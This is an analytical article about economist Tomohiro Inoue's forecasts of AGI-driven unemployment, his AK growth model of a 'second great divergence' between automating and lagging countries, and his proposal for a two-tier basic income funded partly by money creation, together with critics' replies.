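# Tomohiro Inoue on AGI, a great divergence and universal basic income

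## The 2016 forecast: general-purpose AI by 2030 and mass unemployment by 2045

Tomohiro Inoue (井上智洋) is a macroeconomist at Komazawa University in Tokyo who writes about how artificial intelligence may affect growth, jobs and incomes. In 2016 he published 人工知能と経済の未来 ("Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy"), subtitled "The Great Employment Collapse of 2030" in translation. He forecast that an AI able to do a wide range of tasks, as a person can, would arrive around 2030, and that by about 2045 only one person in ten would be working. Japan would then need a basic income, a regular, equal and unconditional payment from the state to everyone. Economists have argued about technological unemployment, or job losses caused by new technology, since the Industrial Revolution, and many of them hold that it is local and temporary. Inoue agrees that this was true in the past, but he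 thinks it was true for a particular reason that a sufficiently general AI would remove.

The book came out just as Japanese newspapers took up the subject. In *本書の問題意識と概要* (2019), the Keio University economist Isamu Yamamoto counted the morning-edition articles in the Nikkei, Japan's main business daily, that contained the term "artificial intelligence", and found 107 in 2014, 1,096 in 2016 and 2,199 in 2018. Academic work grew far more slowly, which he attributed partly to a lack of data, since few workplaces had adopted the technology. Inoue also lacked data. In a lecture to officials, summarised in the Japanese land ministry's *２０５０年研究会 ～未来デザインフォーラム～（第３回） 講演要旨* (2018), he conceded that no statistics yet showed AI raising Japan's overall productivity or growth. He expected the effect to appear around 2030, or 2025 at the earliest.

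Inoue had trained in both computer science and economics, the two fields he was combining. According to the land ministry's profile, he studied computer science at Keio's Faculty of Environment and Information Studies, graduating in 1997, then worked at an IT company and earned a doctorate in economics from Waseda University in 2011. He moved to Komazawa as a lecturer in 2015. His books include a Java textbook and one on helicopter money. In February 2015, he and Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, founded the AI社会論研究会, a study group on AI and society.

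### Why 2030

Inoue divides AI into two kinds. Specialised AI (特化型AI) does one or a few tasks, such as playing shogi or sorting images. General-purpose AI, or AGI (汎用AI), can use its intelligence in all sorts of situations, as people do. Inoue set out this distinction in 2018 in *人工知能は未来の経済をどう変えるか？*, where he added that research on AGI had only just begun and that every existing AI was specialised.

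Inoue took the date 2030 from AI researchers, particularly a group working on "whole brain architecture". Their approach is to write a separate machine-learning program to imitate each module of the brain, such as the neocortex or the hippocampus, and then join the programs together. The AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa described the origins of this approach in an interview with Ono (2015), in *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか?*. In the summer of 2013, he and two colleagues began discussing whether deep learning and neuroscience had made a brain-like AI feasible, and at the end of the year they started a study group on the approach. A non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, promoted it.

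Whole brain emulation is a different and much harder project than whole brain architecture. It would copy the brain's entire neural network, some 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, into software. In Inoue's 2018 timeline, the era of whole brain architecture begins in 2030 and the era of emulation only in 2120.

Those ninety years matter a good deal to the economics. An AI built from imitated modules is not a full copy of a brain, so Inoue expected it to lack part of human feeling and sensation. He called this limit the "wall of life", and it is why he thought some creative, managerial and hospitality work would stay with people. An economy with cheap emulations would not have this limit. He forecast that one worker in ten would remain, rather than none, partly because he expected AI to be built from modules.

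Inoue's 2016 conference paper *第二の大分岐* reported that the Initiative expected the research and development to have success in sight by 2030. That is some way short of a product that firms can buy, and the paper treats the date as conditional when it discusses the economy. Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える 第4次産業革命* (2016), a write-up of talks that Inoue and Takahashi gave that August, is less cautious. It says engineers are generally expected to complete whole brain architecture by about 2030.

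Takahashi was more careful at the same event. Nobody had fully proved that the approach works, he said, and he listed what remained open. The brain looks modular at large scale, but researchers find it hard to divide into clean modules at small scale. It was not obvious that each part could be written as a well-defined learning program. Joining many such programs also raised problems beyond ordinary software engineering. Takahashi was deputy head of the Initiative as well as Inoue's co-founder, so the date looks less like an independent forecast than like a research group's target, which reached Inoue through people he worked with. (AI did become much more general in the following decade, but through language models, so the Initiative's reasoning gives little support to the date today.)

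### From one half to one tenth

Inoue summarised the book for a ministry in 2026 on a single slide in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*. He stated without qualification that AGI will appear around 2030 and that unemployment caused by AI will grow serious. He listed two further outcomes as possibilities: explosive growth and, if demand fails to keep up with supply, a great deflationary slump. He presented basic income as the remedy.

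The figure of one in ten predates the book. It appears in the title of an article Inoue wrote for the magazine 週刊エコノミスト in October 2015, which translates roughly as "Jobs that AI will take: in 30 years only a tenth of the population will be able to work". Thirty years from 2015 is 2045, which is also Ray Kurzweil's date for the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Chen (2018) connects the two in *【一流讀書人導讀】《2030年僱用大崩壞》*, a Taiwanese review of the book's Chinese edition. Inoue (2021) reaches the same year more simply in the essay *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era*, where the technology is ready around 2030 and takes about 15 years to spread, so the change is complete around 2045. He was writing about logistics, five years after the book, so the essay doesn't show how he first chose the year. But its argument is the better of the two,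 because employment depends on how many firms have installed a machine and hardly at all on whether the machine is more intelligent than all humans.

The tenth is a tenth of the *population*, which is easy to miss. Chen writes that 90% of people will lose their jobs, and that is a different and larger claim, since children, pensioners and many others have no job to lose. Some rough arithmetic shows the gap. Seiji Nakashio, in *人口減少下でのテクノロジー失業に関する諸問題*, a 2017 paper that cites Inoue's book, gives 63.39 million people in work in Japan in March 2016, and his population figures imply a total of about 127 million. Holding that total fixed:

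| Case | People working | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Japan in March 2016 | 63 million | 50% |
| 49% of jobs go | 32 million | 25% |
| Inoue's one in ten | 13 million | 10% |
| 90% of workers lose their jobs | 6 million | 5% |

So Inoue's forecast means the loss of about four jobs in five.

The 49% in the table derives from the best-known estimate of the time, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. In 2013 they calculated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation within ten to twenty years. In December 2015 the Nomura Research Institute worked with them to produce a figure of 49% for Japan (Recruit Shingaku Soken, 2018). Inoue drew on Frey and Osborne for a chart in his October 2015 article and was still showing it in 2018 and 2026.

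Their estimate alone cannot produce Inoue's figure of one in ten, because a quarter of the population would still be working if every job in the Nomura figure vanished and nothing replaced it. The rest of the fall has to come from AGI. Inoue states in his 2016 paper that he is assuming AGI will appear and will substitute closely for human labour. Inoue (2015), in *The Second Great Divergence*, had already used a growth model to show that the employment rate tends to 0% if substitution is perfect, and he repeats the result in *第二の大分岐* (2017). One tenth lies between the quarter that Frey and Osborne's method would leave and the model's zero. The exact figure depends on a judgement about how much work needs a human being, which no data from 2015 could have settled.

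Later researchers have criticized the Frey and Osborne figure. Yamamoto (2019), in *ＡＩと雇用（下） 業務高度化通じ競争力向上*, pointed out that it assumes everyone in an occupation does identical tasks. When OECD researchers used data on what individual workers do, the share at high risk dropped to around 10%. The core of the method was also a set of subjective judgements by machine-learning experts, which statistical refinement cannot make more accurate. Koichi Iwamoto of the government-affiliated institute RIETI wrote in *人工知能（AI）等と「雇用の未来」「人材育成・働き方」* that hardly anyone took the "half of all jobs" number seriously any more, and he blamed the Japanese media for repeating it while ignoring the research that followed.

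Inoue had made part of this criticism himself. In the August 2016 talk he warned that Frey and Osborne show only which jobs machines could technically replace. Firms also compare the cost of the machine with the cost of the worker, he said, so nobody could yet tell whether the listed jobs would disappear. Nakashio describes a case where the machine was cheaper. The insurer Fukoku Life paid about 200 million yen for a system built on IBM's Watson, plus 15 million a year for maintenance. It expected to save 140 million a year by cutting 34 staff, so the system would pay for itself in under two years.

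The weakness of Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate matters less to Inoue's forecast than one might expect, because the forecast depends mostly on AGI. For the same reason, citing them makes the one-in-ten figure look more empirical than it is.

### The job-changing argument

Inoue's case for a break with history does not need the one-in-ten figure at all. He has given it in much the same form since 2016, and the clearest version is a 2025 article by Inoue, *なぜ AI 時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？*. It goes roughly like this:

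- New machines have always destroyed some jobs. Power looms finished off the handloom weavers, cars the coachmen, and electronic computers the people who did calculations by hand.
- Unemployment did not rise over the long run, because the people who lost those jobs moved to others.
- They could move because a person has general intelligence. The same individual can potentially play shogi, tell a cat from a dog, do office work and talk to customers, while each machine was stuck with its own task.
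- Specialised AI is one more machine of the old type, so workers can still move out of its way.
- AGI can learn the new job as well. A displaced worker may arrive to find that it is already there.

His 2026 slides add an explanation of why workers move between sectors. Machines make farming more productive, food gets cheaper, and people buy more of it until they have enough. After that, further productivity gains reduce the need for farm workers, who move to industry. The same process in industry then moves workers to services. After IT and AI do the same to services, the diagram ends in a question mark. Employment in a trade largely depends on how strongly demand responds to price. It can hold up if people buy a lot more when the good gets cheaper, but it falls if they already have all they want.

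A standard model in labour economics helps to locate the step that is really new. Yoji Inaba, in *AIはどのように職を奪うか*, goes through the model that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published in 2003. In it, output is

Y = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital and β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. Because L_R and C are simply added together, a computer is a perfect substitute for a routine worker, and the routine wage falls to the price of the computer. Workers escape by moving into L_N, which no machine can enter. Inoue's AGI amounts to putting capital inside the second term too, and then there is nowhere left to escape to.

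In the model, perfect substitution fixes the wage at the machine's cost, so a person willing to work for that amount may still find a job. Inoue partly acknowledged this in 2016, when he said that the outcome would depend on how far real wages fall. Mass unemployment in his sense could therefore appear in the statistics as many people working for less than they need to live on. The difference matters little for his purposes, since either outcome leaves people without enough income to live on, but it matters a lot for anyone checking his forecast against the employment rate.

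Governments usually fight unemployment by stimulating demand. He also concluded in the 2016 talk that, with AGI and general-purpose robots, stimulus might still raise demand, but the machines would meet the extra demand without any new hiring.

### Objections and replies

Economists usually reply that Inoue has committed the lump-of-labour fallacy, which assumes that the world contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. The historical record seems to support them. Business Labor Trend's *働き方の未来* (2017) gives the example of Japanese railway staff, who used to sell tickets at a window and punch them at the barrier. Machines now do both, but most of those people did not end up unemployed, because stations had other work and new shops opened inside them.

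In the 2018 lecture, Inoue accepted that technical progress had never raised unemployment over the long run, but said that nothing guaranteed the pattern would continue. He argued that the lump-of-labour fallacy does not show that technological unemployment never existed, only that people got out of it by changing jobs. He also thought that this way out was getting worse even before AGI, because office workers who lost their jobs to IT were moving down into low-paid manual work instead of up into professional work. This is a good reply to the lump-of-labour objection, because Inoue can accept that new work will appear and still ask whether people or machines will do it.

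His evidence that the break might already have started was much weaker. He pointed to the fall in US labour-force participation since 2000, but acknowledged that participation in Japan had been rising, perhaps only because the economy was doing well.

Others answered that Japan was running short of workers anyway. Nakashio describes a government that wanted AI to fill gaps in a shrinking workforce, although the economy ministry still projected that employment would fall by 2030, by 7.35 million if Japan changed nothing and by 1.61 million if it embraced the new technology. Inoue replied that the shortages and surpluses were in different kinds of work. Software was reducing office work, while trucking and other physical jobs, which were short of workers, could not be automated until suitable robots arrived. He expected shortages and surpluses to coexist until about 2030.

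The deepest objection, which Nakashio made in 2017, is that AGI was nowhere near. He argued that scientists did not understand the brain they proposed to imitate, that a robot with human dexterity was a long way off, and that cost, regulation and resistance would slow everything down. He quoted the mathematician Noriko Arai of the National Institute of Informatics, who held that AI only processes data statistically and does not understand meaning, so nobody can guarantee its answers. Arai was describing the systems of the time. People who doubt AGI can still expect many job losses, and Arai herself was concerned about employment. Her contribution to NIRA's *人工知能の近未来* (2015) was titled "White-collar workers replaced by robots".

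Masazumi Wakatabe (2016), in *経済学者は人工知能の夢を見るか*, told a government panel that how far AI would develop was a matter for scientists and engineers, and that economists should work out which institutions and policies a "second machine age" would require. Kotaro Tsuru (2021), in *The Economics of AI*, attributed the pessimism of the mid-2010s to a vague picture of AI as a robot with nearly human intelligence. Inoue assumed something very close to this, but he stated the assumption and derived its consequences, which makes his argument much easier to challenge.

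Inoue told the land ministry's officials that many AI researchers doubted whether anyone could build AGI. He did not try to refute them, but said the chance that AI and robots would take a large share of people's jobs was "not that low" and that the Japanese were too reluctant to think about worst cases. This position is more defensible than the book's, because a country can sensibly insure itself against an outcome it thinks unlikely without accepting the forecasts for 2030 and 2045 or the figure of one person in ten.

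Nakashio doubted the timing but came close to accepting the argument itself. He wrote that if AI and robots spread through every sector, people would eventually have nowhere to go. But he disputed the assumption that society would passively let this happen, since it could decide democratically where to use the machines and where not to.

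## The growth model behind the "second great divergence"

Nakashio suggests that a democracy could keep machines out of some kinds of work, but in Inoue's theory this would hold back growth. In his 2018 lecture to the land ministry, Inoue warned that a country that avoided AI and robots for fear of unemployment would stagnate, while growth rates in heavily automated countries would rise year after year. He calls this split the "second great divergence" (第二の大分岐). He derives it from a small growth model that he has barely changed in a decade. His 2015 paper and the 2017 journal version have the same abstract, and he was still showing the equations to officials in 2026.

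### Three kinds of economy

Inoue divides economic history by the inputs to production and whether people can make more of them. His 2016 paper starts with the farming economy that took shape after about 10,000 BC, where the inputs were land and labour. Because people could not make more land, they needed more workers to grow more food. That meant having more children, who ate the extra food. When farming techniques improved, population rose until income per person was back near subsistence. Economists call this the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus, and it held for most of recorded history.

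The Industrial Revolution put machines where land had been. For Inoue the decisive difference is that a machine is itself a product. An economy can invest part of its output in machines, which produce more output, part of which pays for more machines. Britain's population grew faster than ever before in this period, but output outran it and living standards kept rising. This is his "mechanised economy", and the usual formula for it is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

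Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (the machines), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often put at about a third. In an example from Inoue's 2018 slides, if two machines and five workers make three cars, then four machines and ten workers make six. Four machines with only five workers make fewer than six, and each further machine adds less than the one before.

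In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, investment speeds up growth for a while, but eventually new machines only replace the ones wearing out, and output per person then grows only if technology improves. Inoue uses this to explain why China, India and post-war Japan could grow at 7% or 10% while they were still building up capital, and why today's Japan and United States, which have largely finished, grow at only 1% or 2%. Electric motors, cars and computers changed daily life enormously, but production still needed both machines and people.

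An AGI that could replace most human labour would end that. Capital, including the AI, would be the only input left, and the formula would become Y = AK. Thomas Piketty had called this a "pure robot economy". Inoue settled on "purely mechanised economy" (純粋機械化経済), which became the title of his 2019 book.

The jump from one formula to the other looks abrupt, but a standard piece of economics connects them. Suppose that part of the capital, M, consists of AI and robots, and that each unit of it does the work of one person. The rest, K₁, is ordinary equipment. Then

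Y = A·K₁^α·(L + M)^(1−α)

M can grow without limit, while L is limited by the size of the population. As M grows, human workers become a negligible share of the workforce, firms split their capital between the two kinds in fixed proportions, and output becomes a constant times AK. Diminishing returns came from adding more equipment to the same number of workers, so they disappear when machine workers increase along with the equipment.

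### How fast the growth rate rises

The derivation takes three equations, which Inoue's 2026 slides set out on one page:

Y = AK

K̇ = sY − δK

Ȧ/A = g

A dot means change per year, s is the share of output that the country invests, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and g is the rate of technical progress. Divide the second equation by K, and capital turns out to grow at sA − δ. Output is A times K, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Since A starts at A₀ and grows at g, the result is

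Ẏ/Y = sA₀e^(gt) − δ + g

Everything on the right-hand side is constant except e^(gt), which rises every year. Better technology makes each machine produce more, so the same investment rate buys more new machines, and no diminishing returns slow the process.

Inoue's slides don't give the parameters numerical values. The illustration here uses s = 0.2, A₀ = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and g = 0.02, and compares the result with a Cobb-Douglas economy that has the same technical progress and a capital share of one third. Population is constant in both economies, and output starts at 1.

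| Year | AK: growth rate | AK: output | Cobb-Douglas: growth rate | Cobb-Douglas: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0 | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 6.0% | 2.4 | 3.0% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 10.4% | 11.9 | 3.0% | 3.3 |

(The Cobb-Douglas rate is g/(1−α), or 0.02 divided by two thirds. Inoue's 2018 slides round this to "approximately g".)

The two economies start out growing at the same rate, but forty years later one is more than three times as rich as the other. Dentsu-ho, the magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, described a much faster acceleration, saying that growth in an AK economy could theoretically go from 2% in the first year to 4% in the second and 8% in the third. Under the formula, that would require technology to improve by about 70% a year. If technology improves by 2% a year, the term that contains it takes 35 years to double.

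With a starting value A₀ of 0.2, the machines would wear out faster than the economy replaced them, and the whole path would come about twenty years later. No country would dismiss its workers at that stage. According to Dentsu-ho, Inoue expected a hybrid of the two economies until about 2030.

A dramatic rise in growth therefore has to come mostly from g. The 2026 slides mention a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that growth of 30% a year or more is possible. The illustrative economy would take 85 years to reach 30%, or about 14 if technology improved by 10% a year instead of 2%.

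In the older version of the theory, people supply the technical progress. Inoue's 2018 slides show the purely mechanised economy as a loop of machines making machines, with a human outside the loop doing research and development. In a lecture that year, he also left management and product planning to people. His colleague Koichi Takahashi had argued at a 2016 event, written up by Hitachi, that if production is capital multiplied by science and technology, using AI to advance science would create a much larger feedback than using it in factories. Inoue (2025), in *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?*, adopts this idea in his own theory, so that automated research speeds up technical progress and growth rates rise exponentially.

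The two versions deserve separate judgements, because the older one needs no runaway improvement in AI. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, hold a similar combination of views today. They find an intelligence explosion implausible and are convinced that explosive growth will come anyway. (They also run a startup that aims to automate all work, so they are hardly neutral.)

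### Where the income goes

Inoue's papers conclude that labour's share of income approaches 0% and capital's approaches 100%. This follows from the formula containing L + M, in which a person and a machine that do the same job earn the same. Human workers therefore receive (1−α)·L/(L + M) of all income. If α is one third, their share is two thirds with no robots, under 7% with nine robot workers for every human, and under 1% with ninety-nine.

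Wages can rise even as workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. As in the Autor, Levy and Murnane model, the wage depends on what the machine earns, but here those earnings rise with technology, so pay could grow at 2% while output grows at 10%. Pay would fall if robots got cheaper to build. Inoue's result shows who gets nearly all of the gains, but not whether workers end up poorer than today.

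Critics are most likely to attack the assumption of perfect substitution, and Inoue seems to contradict it himself when he says that creative, managerial and hospitality work will stay with people. This exception matters less for the distribution of income than it appears to. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises the papers from a September 2025 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, whose contributors had to assume very powerful AI and work out the consequences. One of them, Pascual Restrepo, showed mathematically that labour's share of income approaches zero even when humans keep some economic role. In his model, wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work. So Inoue can expect one worker in ten to remain in work and still conclude that almost all income goes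 to the owners of machines, which is why his 2015 paper already proposed a basic income for people without capital.

In 2017 he also published a book with Motoaki Saito, a supercomputer developer, on whether AI would bring capitalism to an end. Under the model, capitalism ends in one sense and continues in another. The 2016 paper identifies existing capitalism with the Cobb-Douglas economy, which does end. But the paper also describes the loop of investment and output as what Marxists call the self-expansion of capital, and that loop continues without interruption in the AK economy. Wage labour disappears, but private ownership remains unless people decide to change it.

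### Who takes off first

The name "great divergence" comes from the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, who asked in a 2000 book why north-western Europe pulled away from the richest parts of China around 1800, after the two had long been about equally prosperous. He attributed this largely to accessible coal and to the land and resources of the Americas. Inoue uses the term for the wider split between countries that mechanised and those that did not. He notes that his charts show the first divergence in income per person and the second in the growth rate.

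He has explained the first divergence in two ways. In the 2016 paper, he wrote that Asia and Africa stagnated and even grew poorer because the West plundered them. In the 2018 lecture, he said they simply failed to adopt machines. The difference affects the forecast, because a country that merely failed to adopt a technology can adopt it later.

Inoue also argues that in each industrial revolution, the country that first spread the key "general-purpose technology" became dominant. Britain did this with steam, and the United States did it with engines and electric motors and again with computers and the internet. A general-purpose technology affects every industry and leads to a chain of further inventions. Inoue argued in 2016 that AGI would qualify but that specialised AI did not, because it was an offshoot of the computer. Three cases with one change of leader are a weak basis for a rule,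 and Inoue's own prediction has changed. He told the land ministry that he used to expect the United States to lead the next round too, but had recently come to think it would be China. He expected one of the two to take off first.

He was more worried about Japan. It was the first Asian country to take off in the first divergence, while China and India were left behind, but he thought the second might reverse that order. He expected this because of what he calls "brain capitalism" (頭脳資本主義), an economy in which a company's sales and a nation's GDP depend on the quality of workers' minds much more than on the number of workers. Value comes from AI development, research, design and marketing, and countries compete worldwide for people who can do this work. He thought Japan was barely competing, and pointed to struggling regional universities, academics with less time for research and a fall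 in published papers. He also thought Japan should not copy Germany's "Industry 4.0", because that programme was aimed mostly at manufacturing, while services made up more than 70% of Japanese GDP.

In *純粋機械化経済* (2019), whose subtitle translates as "Brain Capitalism and the Decline of Japan", Inoue extends the scheme to three divergences, in the Neolithic, the industrial age and the age of AI. In the last chapter, Inoue asks whether states or platform companies will be at the centre of the new economy.

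Brain capitalism fits the older version of the model well, because when machines produce and people invent, a country's growth depends on its inventors. It fits the 2025 version badly, since AI that automates research would devalue good minds too. A country would then need capital and access to the best AI. Inoue's advice has moved in that direction. In 2018 he wanted more money for research and education, while the 2025 paper recommends that Japan put national funds into developing AGI.

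In his 2026 slides, Inoue goes further and states that the rising countries will rule the stagnating ones, as the West ruled much of Asia. This may be a reasonable fear, but the equations don't support it because they describe one economy at a time, with no trade, foreign ownership or armies.

### Bottlenecks, land and energy

The AK formula has no scarce input, but some tasks might still need people, and machines need energy, materials and space. In *Economics in the Age of AI* (2026), a thought experiment written for RIETI, Kenta Ikeuchi imagines a society that has automated everything, including much of government, and concludes that land, good locations, energy and rare metals would still be limited. Inoue ought to take these limits seriously, because his own account of the Malthusian trap rests on one of them. Farming societies stagnated because land cannot be produced, and that remains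 true in an automated economy.

In this model, a few irreplaceable tasks slow growth but do not keep it normal. Suppose that a tenth of income goes to something machines cannot make, whether human work, land or energy. Output is then Y = A·K^0.9·L^0.1, where L now stands for the scarce input, whose supply is fixed. With the same illustrative numbers as before, growth is 2.9% at the start, 5.2% after 20 years and 7.9% after 40, compared with 10.4% in the pure AK case. Growth no longer rises forever, but its ceiling is g divided by 0.1, or 20% a year.

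However, the Cobb-Douglas assumption favours rapid growth, because it lets ever more machines compensate for ever less of the scarce input. This isn't always possible. If every new drug needs a human trial that takes years, the drugs developed by a million extra AI scientists would still have to wait for trials. When each unit of output needs a fixed amount of the scarce input, growth is limited by how quickly people or machines find ways to use less of it. The dispute over explosive growth is largely about which of these cases is closer to reality, and Inoue's model assumes that machines can compensate.

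According to Agrawal and colleagues, Ben Jones argues in his contribution to the conference volume that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still limit the speed of innovation. These limits weaken the 2025 version of Inoue's theory most, because it relies on technical progress speeding up. They affect the version in which technology improves at a steady 2% and machines accumulate less. Jones also found that AI covering a broad range of tasks matters more than narrow superintelligence. Inoue agrees on this point, since his 2025 article judges whether an AI is general by the breadth of its abilities, not by whether it outsmarts the cleverest human.

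Growth is also harder to measure in a real economy than in the model. Y in the model is a single good, so its growth rate has a clear meaning. Real economies keep adding new goods, and the Stanford economist Phil Trammell, in a conversation published by Epoch AI, points out that real GDP is not a quantity. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue in the conference volume that today's statistics miss free digital services and improvements in quality. A purely mechanised economy could therefore emerge while the published growth rate looks fairly ordinary, which casts some doubt on Inoue's expectation that the effects of AI will show up in the data by about 2030.

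### Whether latecomers catch up

In Solow's model, poor countries grow faster than rich ones until they catch up, because they have few machines and each new one adds a lot to output. Inoue explains the rapid growth of China and India as catching up. In the AK economy, poor countries lose this advantage, because a new machine adds just as much in a country that already has plenty.

But under the formula, switching late does less harm than his forecast suggests. Growth depends only on the investment rate, depreciation and the current level of technology, so a country that switches in year 20 and gets the same technology as the leader will grow at 6% that year and faster every year after, just as the leader does. From then on, the ratio between their incomes stays constant. The size of the second great divergence therefore depends on how long the latecomers take to switch.

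Inoue's 2025 article implies that the delay could be short for AGI. He writes that AGI is software, so it costs little to buy and almost nothing to run, and people all over the world could use it as soon as it exists. Companies would still need years to reorganise their work around it. Immediate worldwide access fits poorly with his 2016 claim that the countries quickest to introduce AGI would leave the others far behind.

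The divergence could still happen, with physical capital as the dividing line, because a purely mechanised economy needs robots as well as software. In the same article, Inoue says that general-purpose robots will spread later, because someone has to buy, install, power and maintain them, and that small firms and developing countries will be especially slow to adopt them. In 2018 he rejected the hope that Japan's strength in manufacturing would give it an advantage, because once AI enters the physical world, companies operating in it have to compete on AI too. In self-driving cars, for example, he expected whoever controlled the AI and the operating system to control the industry.

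That example suggests a different and, on the whole, better argument for a divergence, in which every country uses AGI but only a few own it. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton develop a version of this argument in the conference volume. High fixed costs, network effects and data advantages push the AI industry towards concentration. Workers in countries that import AI can then lose their jobs to the technology and their purchasing power to the foreign monopolist that sells it. Even AI that raises productivity can leave an importing country worse off. This is closer to the plunder in Inoue's 2016 account of the first divergence than to the slow adoption in his 2018 account.

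It also changes the case for Japanese public spending on AGI. If AGI is cheap for everyone, Japan can buy it from abroad and would do better to spend the money on robots, power supply and helping firms adapt. A Japanese AGI would be worth funding mainly if foreign suppliers could charge monopoly prices or cut Japan off, and the Japanese system could compete with theirs.

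## Basic income, money creation and the shortage of demand

Demand never falls short in Inoue's growth model, because there is no money in it and all savings go into new machines. But in his 2018 lecture to the land ministry, he warned that a real purely mechanised economy might produce more than people buy. Those who lose their wages buy less, and the owners of the machines may not buy enough more to make up for it.

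Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, of which 60 goes to workers, who spend all of it, and 40 to owners, who spend half. Consumption is 80, so everything sells as long as firms invest 20. Automation then doubles output to 200 while wages fall to 20. Owners now receive 180 and spend 90, so consumption is 110. If firms want to invest only 50, goods worth 40 go unsold, and firms start cutting prices and production.

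A basic income could close this gap in two ways, and Inoue wants to use both. The government could tax owners 80 and give it to people who spend it all, which raises consumption to 150. Or it could create 40 of new money and hand that out, which also raises consumption to 150 but leaves the owners with their whole income and an extra 40 in the bank.

The weak step is the figure of 50. Explosive growth in the AK model needs a very high rate of investment, while a slump needs firms to invest too little, so the two can't happen at once. Inoue treats each as a possibility. Firms might invest too little if they expect no customers for what the new machines would make, but if machines are that productive, owners also have a strong reason to keep building them.

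More recent writers share this worry. Ikeuchi describes a 2026 paper by Falk and Tsoukalas in which each company gains by replacing staff with AI but loses customers when other companies do the same. Inoue's 2026 slides cite a scenario by Citrini Research in which automation raises productivity but lowers incomes, creating "ghost GDP", output that counts towards GDP but that households can't afford. Inoue told the land ministry that redistribution would therefore help the rich too, since their businesses need customers. This is true of the rich as a group, but each of them would gain even more by avoiding the tax while the others paid it.

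### Creating the money

Inoue published ヘリコプターマネー ("Helicopter Money") in 2016, the same year as his book on AI. The term comes from Milton Friedman, who in 1969 imagined a helicopter dropping $1,000 in banknotes over a community. BIEN's *Helicopter money and basic income* notes that people often confuse helicopter money with basic income. In Friedman's example, the drop happened once and everyone knew it would never happen again, whereas a basic income is regular and taxes can pay for all of it.

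Japan in 2016 was a natural place to propose this, because prices had been flat or falling for most of two decades and the Bank of Japan was buying government bonds on a huge scale without reaching its 2% inflation target. In *ポリシー・ミックス再考*, Nishi (2015) had criticised Japan for raising its consumption tax while loosening monetary policy, and argued that helicopter money would be more effective and more efficient than either policy alone.

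Inoue explains why bond-buying failed in the summary of *Long-term Monetary Policy and Deflationary Recession*, a research project he ran from 2015 to 2023 that is listed in KAKEN, the database of Japan's public research grants. Commercial banks create money when they lend, so the amount of money in circulation depends on whether anyone wants to borrow. If the central bank buys bonds from the banks, they end up with more reserves but no more borrowers. Once interest rates are at zero, the central bank can't do much to make loans more attractive. Government spending puts money straight into people's accounts, so at zero rates it can serve as monetary policy.

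The project also produced a growth model in which faster growth of the money supply leads firms to do more research and development, which speeds up technical progress. Inoue uses it to explain Japan's "lost thirty years", arguing that weak demand and deflation discouraged research and so slowed technical progress and growth. This would matter a good deal for the second great divergence, because a slump would slow a country's take-off. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but it doesn't measure how much of Japan's stagnation came from it.

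Hideo Kumano of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute was an early critic. In *ヘリコプターマネーを疑う* (2016), he argued that people trust government bonds because they expect future taxes to cover the debt. He said a tax cut funded by bonds that the government never has to repay would undermine that trust and could weaken the yen. He did not want Japan to test the policy.

### A basic income in two tiers

Inoue brought the two subjects together in AI時代の新・ベーシックインカム論 ("A New Theory of Basic Income for the AI Age", 2018). The publisher's book site 本がすき。 summarised the book's monetary argument as a move from a bank-centred money system to a citizen-centred one. New money now reaches the public mostly as loans, and Inoue proposes giving some of it to everybody.

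Inoue proposes a basic income with two tiers. Taxes fund a fixed payment that covers part of the cost of living. Newly created money funds a variable payment on top, which the authorities raise when inflation is too low and reduce when it is too high. In a boom, the variable payment could fall to zero. The separation is sensible because, if new money funded the whole basic income, the authorities could fight inflation only by cutting the money people live on.

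The variable tier also partly answers the most serious complaint about modern monetary theory (MMT), the subject of Inoue's 2019 book. MMT holds that a government that issues its own currency can't run out of it, so inflation, rather than the size of the deficit, limits its spending. If prices rise too fast, the government can raise taxes or cut spending. Shigeki Morinobu, research director at the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, argues in *ベーシックインカムと給付付き税額控除* (2024) that parliaments are too slow to do this in time. Japan began discussing measures against soaring land prices in 1989, but its land-value tax took effect only in April 1992, by which time the bubble had burst and prices were falling. He adds that no Japanese supporter of MMT has said anything about how to stop inflation once it starts.

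A monthly payment that follows a rule could change much faster than a tax, but changing it may not be much easier politically. The rule would require the government to cut everyone's income in the months when voters were angriest about prices.

Inoue takes from MMT its account of how banks create money and its relaxed view of public debt. He told the land ministry in 2018 that there was little need to worry about the deficit because the Bank of Japan was steadily buying up the debt, and he compared money to the blood of an anaemic economy. But he departs from MMT on monetary policy. MMT rejects it as a useful tool, according to The Tokyo Foundation's *Using Refundable Tax Credits to Offer Sustained Pandemic Relief* (2020), whereas Inoue's own models are mainstream New Keynesian and give money growth a large role.

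He also disagrees with MMT supporters about jobs. They generally want a job guarantee, under which the state offers work at a fixed wage to anyone who asks. Inoue prefers a basic income, which makes sense given his forecast. A job guarantee works if there is useful work for displaced people to do. If AGI can do nearly all of it more cheaply, the state would be inventing tasks to justify paying them. In his 2026 slides, Inoue says that people have value because they are alive, not because they are useful, and describes a "post-labour society" where hobbies, housework or bringing up children can be the centre of a life.

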